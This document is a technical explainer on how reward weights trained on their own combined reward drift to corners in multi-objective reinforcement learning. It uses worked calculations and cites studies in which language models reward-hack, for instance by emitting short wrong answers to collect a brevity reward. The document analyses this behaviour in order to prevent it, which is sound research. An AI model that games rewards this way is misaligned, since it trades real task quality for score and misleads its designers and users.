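# Learned reward weights: how a mixing weight trained on its own combined reward drifts, and how to prevent it

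## What a learned reward weight is

A learned reward weight is a number that sets how much one of several scores counts in training an AI system, and that is itself adjusted during training. Such weights are used in reinforcement learning, where a system produces some behaviour, receives a numerical score for it, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Much of the recent work concerns language models, which learn this way to solve mathematics problems, write programs and call software tools. Designers who care about several qualities of the output usually score each quality separately, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The weights determine how training trades one quality off against another, and designers must either choose them or build a procedure that does.

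### How a score changes a policy

Researchers call the system being trained the policy. For a language model, the policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a training cycle in which the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to slightly adjust the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network. The cycle then repeats, often thousands of times. Engineers also call these parameters weights, but they are unrelated to reward weights.

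Policy-gradient methods make the change directly. In the notation of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), training performs gradient ascent on G ln π(A | S), where π(A | S) is the probability that the policy gives to action A in situation S, and G is the return, the reward that followed. Each step makes the action more likely if G is positive and less likely if G is negative. Over many samples, these steps increase the average reward. G enters the formula only as a number, so the reason for a high score does not affect the update.

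Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used version of this for language models. The policy produces a group of responses to one prompt, and each response i receives a reward r_i. The response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The group mean replaces the value model, a second network that older methods such as PPO train to provide a point of comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the ranking of responses within a group but loses some of the information about how far apart their rewards were. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with groups of two responses. Rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71, and so do rewards of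 0 and 2.

### Several signals in one number

Most practical problems involve more than one goal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to produce power, irrigate fields and avoid floods. Designers usually combine such goals into one number, with a positive reward for power output, a negative one for each period of unmet irrigation demand, and a large penalty for a flood. Training a language model can also involve several goals. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning for reasoning has mostly optimised accuracy and neglected the length and clarity of the answer, although length affects the cost of running the model and clarity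 affects whether readers can follow the answer. When a model writes programs, a designer may add a reward for the program's speed to the reward for passing the tests.

Each of these separate scores is a reward signal. With K signals R₁, …, R_K and reward weights w₁, …, w_K, the combined reward for a response is

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K.

The expected score of signal i, J_i, is its average value under the current policy, and the average combined reward is J = w₁J₁ + … + w_K J_K. Often one signal, such as correctness, matters most to the designer, and we call it the main reward. An auxiliary reward is a signal that shapes how the policy does the task, such as brevity.

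Conventions for the weights differ. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) uses positive weights that sum to one and takes them as known in advance. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use weights that average one, so the weights for three signals sum to three. The choice hardly matters under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any constant that multiplies all the weights. This report uses non-negative weights that sum to one. A corner is a setting that gives one signal all the weight.

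For the basic policy-gradient method, Lu and colleagues show that the gradient of the combined reward is the weighted sum of the gradients of the separate signals, ∇J = w₁∇J₁ + … + w_K∇J_K. Each signal therefore pushes the policy in its own direction, with a strength scaled by its weight.

Summing the rewards also loses information. With equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer and a well-formatted wrong one can receive the same combined reward, and the policy update then treats them alike. In a mathematics run with equal weights on accuracy, format and length control, Yuan and colleagues saw the combined reward rise from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards had risen to near their maximum, which more than offset the drop in accuracy.

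Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show what such a policy produces. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on mathematics problems and asked it, among other things, for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens (word fragments). After training on the plain sum of correctness and a brevity reward, which any response under 200 tokens earned, it wrote an eight-token line that gave the answer as 1. The share of held-out problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts was 0.481 after training on correctness alone and 0.138 after training on the sum. This is reward hacking in the loose sense of a better score for worse work. Neither reward was faulty in itself, since short correct solutions exist and a user might well want them.

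In both experiments the weights stayed fixed and only the policy moved. They are a warning about how much can depend on the weights.

### Why tuning by hand is laborious

The standard way to find good weights is to pick some, train a policy, look at its behaviour, then change the weights and train again. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process" because the designer stops at the first acceptable result and never learns what the untried weights would have given. The designer also can't calculate the right correction, because outcomes may respond to weights non-linearly. Doubling the reward for power, for example, won't necessarily double the power output. Every trial requires a training run, and the number of trials grows quickly with the number of signals. Three signals leave two free weights, and trying every combination of five values for each takes 25 runs.

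Common sense is sometimes enough to choose reward weights. For a system that answers questions in several languages from English evidence, *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) started with a weight of 1 on each of three rewards, all of which lay between 0 and 1. It then made only one change, halving the weight on answering in the right language so that this reward would not dominate early training at the expense of using the evidence.

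Lowering a reward's weight may barely change a model's behaviour until the cut is large. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, on mathematics with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They held the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Under GRPO, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on problems from the AIME competition by less than half a percentage point. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. Their explanation is that brevity is so much easier to achieve than correctness that training maximises it first under almost any moderate weight.

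Weights that work for one model may not work for another. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the reward weights on three kinds of quality for language models that write formal descriptions of workflows. The weights partly steered a Qwen model but did not steer a Llama model at all. Extra weight on pragmatic quality (roughly, how easily a reader can understand the description) raised it by 0.023 but lowered syntactic quality by 0.079. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the auxiliary reward went to any negative final answer. A split of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the auxiliary reward left a four-billion-parameter model almost as accurate as training on correctness alone, but ruined the 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

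Reward weights are hard to tune by hand, even for an expert. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) had a human expert and a language model each retune an agent's reward weights over five rounds, with the same feedback after every round. The expert's results varied more between rounds than the model's, and large adjustments sometimes made performance worse. These difficulties make it appealing to learn the weights during training, as the policy's parameters are.

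### Four ways to set a weight

Practitioners still commonly fix the weights by hand before training. Lu and colleagues use three such settings as baselines. One favours accuracy, weighting it at 0.5 and conciseness and clarity at 0.25 each.

A designer can instead write a rule in advance that automatically adjusts the weights using statistics gathered during training. In *JudgePanel* (2026), each signal has a target score, and its weight changes in proportion to the gap between the target and the recent average, so signals that fall short of their targets get more weight and those that meet them get less. Yuan and colleagues also use a rule of this kind, as do Lu and colleagues with a different statistic.

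The weights can also learn from an outer objective, which is separate from the combined reward that trains the policy. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) gives a small example with agents that drive in a racing game. The researchers used the reward function behind their best agent as a reference, which the weights being trained could not change. They then took the reward functions of two poor agents and adjusted the weights by gradient descent, first to make the combined reward correlate with the reference on recorded driving and then to match its scale. Retraining the agent with the new weights could improve performance, but it was not always enough.

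The remaining option is joint training, which, unlike the methods above, trains the weights on the combined reward itself. The optimiser already computes which small change in the policy would raise J. With almost no extra computation, it can also find which small change in the weights would raise J, and make both changes. Joint training needs no rule, target scores or reference reward, which is a large part of its appeal. A programmer can also set it up almost by accident, because it only requires marking the weights as trainable.

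*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a mathematically similar case. It blends several fixed policies and trains the mixing weights by gradient ascent on the reward that the blend earns. The weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. If r_i is the average reward of policy i, the objective is w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N, which has the same form as J. However, changing a mixing weight changes behaviour, because it sets how often the system follows each policy, whereas changing a reward weight only changes how training scores behaviour and leaves the system's current responses the same.

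### A worked example

An example with two signals and two responses shows the difficulty and can be calculated by hand. A policy is given one prompt, a math problem, and can respond in two ways. "Solve" means working through the problem, which gives a response that is correct with probability 0.6 and brief with probability 0.2. "Template" means writing only an answer line without any work, as Qwen3-1.7B learned to do, which is never correct and always brief. These numbers are illustrative, and a real template is occasionally correct by luck.

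Let p be the probability that the policy gives to template, so that solve has probability 1 − p. Let a be the reward weight on correctness, which leaves 1 − a for brevity. The expected score for correctness is

J₁ = 0.6(1 − p),

and the expected score for brevity is 0.2(1 − p) + p, or

J₂ = 0.2 + 0.8p.

The combined reward, averaged over the policy's responses, is

J = aJ₁ + (1 − a)J₂.

The designer cares far more about correctness than brevity and wants a = 0.8. At any weight, training will favour the response with the higher average combined reward. Solve averages 0.6a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.4a. Template averages 1 − a, because it earns nothing for correctness and the full reward for brevity.

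| Weight on correctness, a | Solve earns | Template earns | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the designer's choice) | 0.52 | 0.20 | solve |
| 4/7, about 0.571 | 0.43 | 0.43 | neither |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 0.40 | 0.50 | template |

Template scores higher than solve when 1 − a > 0.2 + 0.4a, which simplifies to a < 4/7. Above that threshold, every increase in p lowers J, so a policy trained to increase J moves toward solve from any starting mixture, while below it the policy moves toward template. Equal weights (a = 1/2) are below the threshold, so they favor template, which is consistent with what happened when Li and colleagues gave correctness and brevity the same weight.

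The 4/7 threshold applies to training that follows the average combined reward, as the basic policy-gradient method does. It is not exact for GRPO, because rescaling within each group can shift the balance between the two responses.

With a held at 0.8, solve earns more than twice as much as template, and a would have to fall by more than a quarter before the ranking changed. So far, a has been a constant that the designer controls. What happens to a if training also adjusts it to raise J?

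## Why the weight moves to the signal with the higher score

If training adjusts a to raise J, a moves toward whichever signal has the higher expected score at that moment. This is easiest to see with the policy frozen, so that only the weight can change. Suppose the policy in the worked example gives solve and template equal probability, so p = 0.5. Correctness then averages J₁ = 0.3, brevity averages J₂ = 0.6, and the combined reward is

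J = 0.3a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.6 − 0.3a.

At the designer's choice of a = 0.8, J is 0.36. Every reduction in a raises J, which reaches 0.6 at a = 0. The combined reward rises by two thirds even though the policy still gives the same responses with the same probabilities.

### The maximum lies at a corner

For any p, the derivative of J with respect to a is J₁ − J₂, which in the example equals 0.4 − 1.4p. The derivative doesn't contain a, so J is a straight line in a and, unless its slope is zero, is highest at one end. If the policy uses the template less than 2/7 of the time (about 0.286), correctness has the higher average and a rises to 1; otherwise, above 2/7, a falls to 0.

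Neither end is the 0.8 that the designer wanted. If the policy always solves the problem, the weight moves to a = 1. This is probably the less harmful mistake, but brevity then has no effect on the reward. At exactly p = 2/7, every value of a gives the same J, so 0.8 has no advantage there either.

The same holds for any number of signals. With non-negative weights that sum to one, J is a weighted average of the expected scores J₁, …, J_K, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only when all the weight is on the signal with that score, or on several signals that tie for it. The highest J that the weights can produce is therefore the largest J_i, and a corner always attains it. The designer's priorities set the weights' starting values but don't affect this maximum. J has no term that pulls the weights back to their starting values, which is why some of the remedies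 discussed later add one.

### How softmax weights get there

A gradient step applied directly to the weights can make one of them negative or change their sum. A softmax avoids both problems. Training adjusts unrestricted numbers z₁, …, z_K, known as logits, and computes each weight as w_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)). A small increase in z_i raises w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and lowers every other weight w_j at the rate w_i w_j. Multiplying each of these changes by the matching expected score and adding them up gives

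∂J/∂z_i = w_i(J_i − J).

A signal's logit therefore rises when its expected score is above the current weighted average and falls when that score is below the average. At a = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the average is 0.36. The gradient is 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.36) = −0.048 on the correctness logit and 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.36) = +0.048 on the brevity logit.

With a learning rate of 0.1 on the logits and the policy still frozen, a takes about 90 steps to fall from 0.8 to 4/7, the threshold below which training favours the template. It reaches 0.1 after about 330 steps and 0.01 after about 1,900. The fall slows because the gradient includes the factor w_i, which shrinks along with the weight, so a approaches 0 but never reaches it. The same factor slows any recovery, because a signal that has lost nearly all its weight has a gradient close to zero, even if its score later becomes the highest.

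The same formula is well known for policies, where action probabilities take the place of the reward weights. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), which studies models that can decline to answer, states it for a softmax policy. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gap between such a policy's reward and the best possible reward shrinks at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The slow tail in the example follows the same pattern.

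The closest published match to the reward-weight case is Proposition 2.1 of *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. It covers the paper's blend of fixed policies, provided that their average rewards are not all equal, and it has two parts:

- Concentration: the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero.
- Amplification: if two policies tie for the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

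When two policies tie, the one that starts with the larger weight pulls further ahead. The proof tracks e^(−z_i) for each policy, which is small when the weight is large. For tied policies, the difference between these quantities stays constant while both shrink, so their ratio must grow. To apply this to rewards, suppose correctness and readability both average 0.6, brevity averages 0.2, and the weights start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Brevity's weight goes to zero. Correctness also pulls further ahead of readability, although their scores are equal, so training amplifies an initial difference that may have been only a rough guess.

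However, the proposition is about mixing policies under one reward, so its experiments can show only a limited amount about mixing rewards. In one of them, a small Gemma model learned to answer about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on the A questions pushed the probability of Alice to about 1. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on the A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on the B questions. The model did get better at the task it was trained on, whereas moving weight to the higher-scoring reward signal raises J even if no signal's score improves.

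Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that softmax weights move to a corner in practice. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, they trained one language model on several reasoning tasks with a learned weight on each task. Their weight gradient has the same form, but they step down it instead of up, so weight moves to the task with the lowest score. In the plain version of the method, nearly all the weight jumped to one task, stayed there until another task became the worst, and then jumped again. A planning task called Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps. Stepping down instead of up changes which corner the weights move toward, but J is linear in the weights either way.

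### What "easiest" means for a weight

When the mixing weight is trained, it moves to the signal with the highest score, in whatever units the designer chose. This differs from the drift toward easier signals that Yuan and colleagues describe in training with fixed weights. By easier signals, they mean ones that the policy can learn quickly, such as format and length. In the worked example, a signal that gave every response a score of 1 would attract all the weight. J would reach 1, and the policy would stop learning because all its responses scored the same.

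If the designer adds 0.5 to every correctness score, the best response at any fixed weight stays the same, because solve and template both gain 0.5a. Training under GRPO doesn't change either, since subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the constant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning for language models, makes the general point that the learning signal comes only from the spread of rewards in a group, not from their mean. But the weight does depend on the mean, and at p = 0.5 correctness now averages 0.8 against 0.6 for brevity, so the weight reverses direction and moves toward correctness.

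Expressing brevity as a penalty has a similar effect, though most people would regard this as a matter of taste. A designer could give a brief response 0 and a long one −1, instead of 1 and 0, which subtracts 1 from each score.

| Scoring at p = 0.5 | J₁ (correctness) | J₂ (brevity) | Fixed weight above which training favours solve | A trained weight moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals 0 or 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4/7 | brevity |
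| 0.5 added to correctness | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4/7 | correctness |
| Brevity scored 0 or −1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 4/7 | correctness |

A designer could choose an offset that moves the weight to the intended signal. In the example, adding anything more than 1 to correctness makes it the higher-scoring signal at every p, so the weight always goes to a = 1. But the designer could have set a = 1 by hand, without training the weight.

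The units of each signal also matter. If correctness is scored out of ten instead of one, its average at p = 0.5 is 3. The larger scale also affects a policy trained with fixed weights, but a designer who notices can cancel the effect by dividing the weight on correctness by ten. A trained weight on correctness goes up instead, which makes the imbalance worse.

*What Broke & Why* also warns that summing several rewards makes the optimiser collapse onto the one with the highest variance. So the policy responds to how much a score varies between responses, while the weight responds to how high the score is on average.

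In GRPO, however, the advantages in a group sum to zero whatever the reward weights are. At the start of an update, when the policy is still the one that generated the responses, the average advantage therefore has zero gradient with respect to the weights. Ramesh and colleagues ran into a related problem with their task weights. The GRPO objective can be zero both when every response to a prompt fails and when every response succeeds, so it can't be used to tell which task is going badly. They updated the weights using the raw rewards instead. Joint training with GRPO would probably need raw rewards too, which would bring back the dependence on offsets and units.

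A method can avoid the offset problem by basing the weights on gradients, because adding a constant to a score leaves its gradient unchanged. The rule that Lu and colleagues derive does this. It raises the weight on a signal whose gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the other signals' gradients.

### Weights with no upper limit

If nothing forces the weights to sum to one, the derivative of J with respect to w_i is J_i. The weight of a signal with a positive average then grows at every step without limit, while the weight of a signal with a negative average shrinks. If the program forbids negative weights, the shrinking weight stops at zero. Otherwise it goes below zero, and training starts to reward the opposite of what the signal measures.

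In the worked example at p = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds 0.03 to the weight on correctness and 0.06 to the weight on brevity. After 100 steps the weights have gone from 0.8 and 0.2 to 3.8 and 6.2, and J has risen from 0.36 to 4.86, again without any change in the responses. Under GRPO only the weights' shares of the total matter, and correctness's share has dropped from 0.8 to 0.38. It continues toward one third, which is well below 4/7 but not a corner. With the basic policy-gradient method, the overall growth also matters because it acts like a steadily rising learning rate.

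The result depends on how the code represents the weights. Programmers often keep a weight positive by training its logarithm. Each weight's growth rate then depends on its own size as well as its signal's score. In the example, the weight on correctness grows out of control first, because its larger starting value, 0.8 against 0.2, more than makes up for correctness's lower average score. Weights on signals with negative average scores shrink toward zero but never reach it.

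Weights can also grow without limit outside reward sums. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines the probabilities of several expert models, with each expert's weight as an exponent, and chooses the weights to maximise expected reward. Its appendix gives an example with one expert and two possible outputs in which no finite weight is best, because the expected reward keeps getting closer to its upper limit as the weight goes to infinity.

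Training tries to make losses small, so it favors low weights on them instead of high ones, and it can minimize the total by multiplying every positive loss by zero. *Improving Generalization Ability of Countermeasures for New Mismatch Scenario* (2023) gives each of its losses a learned weight of 1/(2λ²) and adds a term ln(1 + λ²) for each one to rule out such trivial solutions. Without that term, training could reduce the total by making λ ever larger.

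### Weights chosen for each response

A single weight for all situations is crude, so a designer might reasonably want a small network that reads each prompt and outputs the weights for it. If the network trains on the combined reward, though, the corner argument applies to each prompt separately. For prompts that the policy usually answers correctly, all the weight goes to correctness. On hard problems, where correct answers are rare, the weight goes to brevity, and the policy loses the correctness signal it needs to improve.

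It gets worse if the network also reads the response before choosing the weights. For each response, the highest combined reward comes from putting all the weight on whichever signal gave that response its highest score. The sum has turned into "the best of the signals":

R = max(R₁, …, R_K).

In the worked example, a response now earns 1 if it is correct or brief, and 0 if it is both wrong and long. If correctness and brevity are independent, a solve response is wrong and long with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so solve averages 0.68. Template averages 1 because it is always brief. Even if correctness and brevity aren't independent, solve can't average more than 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so template still scores higher.

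The maximum also discards information that the weighted sum keeps. At the designer's weights, a correct and brief answer earns 1, a correct but long one earns 0.8, and a wrong but brief one earns 0.2. With weights chosen per response, all three earn 1, so the policy gets no extra reward for being both correct and brief.

Weights that vary with the situation can work if they are trained on something other than the combined reward. In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) use a network that sets how much a curiosity bonus counts relative to the task reward in each state of a simulated environment. They train it to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task reward that follows. They also keep the weight within a fixed range and penalise distance from a default value, partly to stop it from collapsing to extremes.

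### An early case: Adapt-to-Learn

Researchers have used joint training on purpose. *Adaptive Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes Adapt-to-Learn, a method that Joshi and Girish Chowdhary released in 2021. It starts with a policy that controls a simulated robot well and adapts it to a version of the robot with different physics. The test robots were Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, standard simulated bodies that learn to move forward. In the new version of HalfCheetah, gravity was 15 instead of 9.81, total mass was 35 instead of 14, and damping and friction were also different.

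Two signals train the policy. One is the environment's reward r. The other is a penalty ζ, which measures how far the robot's movement departs from what the original policy would have produced under the original physics. A mixing coefficient β between 0 and 1 combines them:

r′ = (1 − β)r − βζ.

At β = 1 the policy only imitates the old behaviour ("adaptation" in the paper), and at β = 0 it learns only from the environment ("exploration").

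Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the policy to raise the total mixed reward, discounted over time. The second runs the updated policy to record new test trajectories of the robot's behaviour, then updates β by gradient ascent on the same total. A sigmoid, the two-option version of a softmax, keeps β between 0 and 1. In all three tasks, β starts at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.1.

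Joshi reports that the mix gave more weight to adaptation for Hopper and HalfCheetah. For Walker2d, it first gave more weight to exploration, then quickly shifted to adaptation. Joshi presents the method as a success, saying that it combines adaptation and exploration smoothly and needs much less data than learning the new task without it.

The printed update for β doesn't match the printed reward. Differentiating (1 − β)r − βζ with respect to β gives −(r + ζ), but the supplement's update changes β in proportion to r − ζ. The difference matters because the two can have opposite signs. If a robot earns 2 in reward with a penalty of 0.5, the correct derivative is −2.5 and lowers β, while the printed one is +1.5 and raises it. The text also says that a positive r − ζ should favour exploration, which would make sense if β multiplied r, but in the printed reward β multiplies ζ. The formulas alone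 don't show which version the experiments used.

The corner argument still applies with the correct derivative. The two signals are r and −ζ, and their difference is r + ζ. Since ζ is a divergence, it is never negative on average, so if a robot's total reward were positive, training would push β toward 0 and phase out imitation, whether or not imitation was helping the robot learn. The printed update has a similar weakness, because it compares points for moving forward with a divergence between probability distributions, and these have no common unit.

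Collecting fresh trajectories doesn't solve this. It does give a more accurate estimate of how the current policy scores, since old recordings describe the previous policy and can mislead, but the weight still follows the difference between the two signals' averages. In the worked example at p = 0.5, a thousand new responses would average about 0.3 for correctness and 0.6 for brevity, so the weight would move toward brevity more reliably than before. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), the policy also trains on the sum of a task reward and a learned one, but the learned reward's parameters follow the gradient of the task reward alone, so merely inflating the sum doesn't improve their objective.

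In the robot experiments, shifting weight to the original policy may well have been sensible, because that policy was good at a closely related task. A run with β fixed at 0.5 would have helped to show whether changing β made a difference, but the supplement plots the learned β for each robot without comparing it to a fixed one.

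## What happens when the policy and the weight learn together

With the policy frozen at p = 0.5, the weight on correctness, a, falls from 0.8 toward 0. In joint training, the policy also changes. At a = 0.8 it shifts toward solve, because solve earns 0.52 and template earns 0.20. More solving raises the average correctness score. If that average overtakes the average brevity score before a has dropped too far, a stops falling and starts to rise.

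### Two stable ends

In the worked example, the slopes of the combined reward J are

dJ/dp = 0.8 − 1.4a and dJ/da = 0.4 − 1.4p.

The direction in which the policy and the weight each move depends only on the other's value. The policy's slope changes sign at a = 4/7 and the weight's at p = 2/7, which gives four regions.

| | Template used less than 2/7 of the time | Template used more than 2/7 of the time |
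|---|---|---|
| a above 4/7 | p falls, a rises: ends at solve | p falls, a falls: could end at either |
| a below 4/7 | p rises, a rises: could end at either | p rises, a falls: ends at template |

The combined reward can also take a form that makes the shape easier to see:

J = 3/7 − 1.4(p − 2/7)(a − 4/7).

At p = 2/7 and a = 4/7, both slopes are zero and J is 3/7, or about 0.43. This point is a saddle, because J rises if p and a move away from it in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction. Training could stay there, but even the slightest disturbance would push it away.

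Training can settle at two points. At one, the policy always solves and a = 1, so J = 0.6. At the other, it always uses the template and a = 0, so J = 1. Any small change possible at either point lowers J.

A feedback loop drives training toward these outcomes. More weight on brevity trains the policy to write shorter responses, which raises the average brevity score, and the higher average then shifts more weight to brevity. The same can happen with correctness. Fixed weights still shape the policy, but a higher score doesn't change them.

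When the policy and the weights can both change, the highest possible J is the highest score that any policy can reach on any single signal. Brevity can reach 1 and correctness only 0.6, so the template end is the global maximum of J and the solve end is only a local one. Joint training reaches the solve end only because gradient ascent climbs from where it starts instead of searching every combination of p and a.

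### A race between the weight and the policy

The worked example starts at p = 0.5 and a = 0.8, in the upper right region of the table, where both fall at first. Training ends at the template if a drops below 4/7 before p drops below 2/7, and at solve if p drops below its threshold first.

Suppose p and a are each a sigmoid of one logit, and training moves both logits up the slope of J. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, the two numbers change at the rates

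dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]² (0.8 − 1.4a)

da/dt = r [a(1 − a)]² (0.4 − 1.4p),

where r is the weight's learning rate divided by the policy's. The factor p(1 − p) comes in twice, once because the sigmoid scales the gradient on the logit and once because it scales the effect of the logit on p. The same goes for a.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves an expression that integrates exactly. Define

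F(p) = −0.4/p − 0.6 ln(p/(1 − p)) − 1/(1 − p)

G(a) = −0.8/a + 0.2 ln(a/(1 − a)) − 0.6/(1 − a).

Then F(p) − G(a)/r stays constant throughout a run. The boundary between the runs that end at solve and those that end at template is the path that leads into the saddle. The starting point lies on that path when

r = [G(0.8) − G(4/7)] / [F(0.5) − F(2/7)] = 0.980 / 0.550 ≈ 1.78.

So the policy and the weight end at the template if the weight's learning rate is more than about 1.8 times the policy's, and at solve if it is lower. Numerical integration gives the same result. The table shows one run on each side of this threshold. The policy's learning rate is 0.1 in both runs, while the slow weight's is 0.1 and the fast weight's is 0.3.

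| Steps | Slow weight: p | Slow weight: a | Slow weight: J | Fast weight: p | Fast weight: a | Fast weight: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 250 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.98 | below 0.01 | 0.98 |

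With the slow weight, a dips to about 0.74 at around step 150, when p passes 2/7, and then recovers. With the fast weight, the policy also improves at first, and the template share drops from 0.50 to about 0.42. Then a crosses 4/7 and the policy starts getting worse. The template share is nearly the same in both runs for the first 50 steps.

A designer who compared the two runs by their combined reward would probably keep the wrong model. At step 500, the combined reward is 0.95 with the fast weight and 0.51 with the slow one, but the fast-weight policy gets the right answer about 3% of the time and the slow-weight policy about 55%.

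The threshold of 1.8 depends on the details of the optimiser. If training adjusts p and a directly instead of through logits, the same calculation gives about 1.14. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each gradient to a roughly constant size, so the outcome depends mainly on how far each logit has to move, and the threshold is closer to 1.2. GRPO also changes the relative size of the policy's and the weight's updates, because dividing by the group's standard deviation affects the policy's updates but not those of a weight trained on raw rewards.

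### What decides the outcome

When a starts at 0.8, the threshold for r changes quickly with the share of templates the policy already produces.

| Template share at the start | Training ends at template if the weight's learning rate exceeds |
|---|---|
| below 2/7 | never |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times the policy's |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the policy's |
| 0.6 | 0.85 times the policy's |
| 0.7 | 0.45 times the policy's |

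A model that already solves the problem most of the time is therefore safe at any speed if the weight a starts above 4/7. A higher starting weight also helps. At p = 0.5, increasing the initial a from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the threshold from 1.8 to about 6.7.

Joint training can do better than a badly chosen fixed weight. Suppose the policy uses the template only 20% of the time and the two rewards start with equal weights. If a stays at 0.5, training favours the template until the policy uses nothing else. If the weight learns, it moves toward correctness, because correctness averages 0.48 and brevity only 0.36. Training stops favouring the template once a passes 4/7, and this happens before the policy has shifted too far toward the template as long as the weight's learning rate is more than about 0.34 times the policy's. A faster weight is therefore safer in this case, whereas it is riskier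 when starting from p = 0.5 and a = 0.8.

An arbitrary choice of scoring convention can also decide whether the model learns to solve problems. Adding 0.5 to every correctness score doesn't change the policy's slope, but it moves the point where the weight changes direction from p = 2/7 to p = 9/14, or about 0.64. The start at p = 0.5 is then on the safe side of that point, so the run with the fast weight ends at solve instead of template.

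So drift toward the easier signal isn't inevitable, and it isn't always harmful. But even in the good outcome, the weight moves away from the designer's 0.8. This does no harm in the worked example, because solve is the only alternative to the template. But suppose the policy could also write a concise solution, correct with probability 0.55 and brief with probability 0.9. At a = 0.8 the concise solution earns 0.62 and the ordinary one 0.52, so training prefers the concise one, presumably as the designer intended. Once a passes about 0.93, the ordinary solution earns more. A weight that drifts to 1 would therefore train the policy to stop writing the concise solution, even though it is only slightly less likely to be correct and much more likely to be brief.

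The weight approaches 1 slowly, so a short run may end before it gets close. If the weight's learning rate is a hundredth of the policy's, the weight will hardly move in most runs, but then there is little point in training it.

### Direct experiments are scarce

A clean test would train the same policy twice from the same start, once with fixed weights and once with weights trained on the combined reward, and record the weights throughout. The fixed-weight run is needed because an easy signal can take over even when the weights don't change, as Yuan and colleagues saw with format and length. Li and colleagues found that changing the fixed weights mostly affected when an auxiliary reward took over, rather than where training ended up.

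None of the published experiments below makes this comparison. One reason may be that designers usually still set the weights by hand, as Nguyen and Nguyen note about curiosity bonuses.

Adapt-to-Learn, the robot method that trains its coefficient β on its own mixed reward, comes closest. Joshi also tested it on a "crippled" HalfCheetah with no power in its front leg, so the old policy was a poor guide. β moved close to zero, which put nearly all the weight on the environment's reward. In learning curves averaged over five runs, performance dropped slightly at first, but the method then outperformed the baselines.

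The learned weight may be working as intended, but the experiment can't separate a weight that finds the useful signal from one that follows the higher score, because the more useful signal here also has the higher score. A robot with a dead leg can't move as the original did, so the imitation penalty is large, and that alone pushes β down. The baselines were PPO from a random start, PPO started from the old policy, and direct use of the old policy, so again there was no run with a fixed β.

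For the three main tasks in these experiments, β's learning rate of 0.1 is roughly 6,700 to 11,500 times the policy's, which lies between 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. These ratios aren't comparable with the 1.8 threshold, because the policies are networks with 10,000 to 28,000 parameters, and a small change to every parameter can alter behaviour a lot. The right comparison would use how quickly the two signals' average scores change relative to β, which can't be determined from the learning rates.

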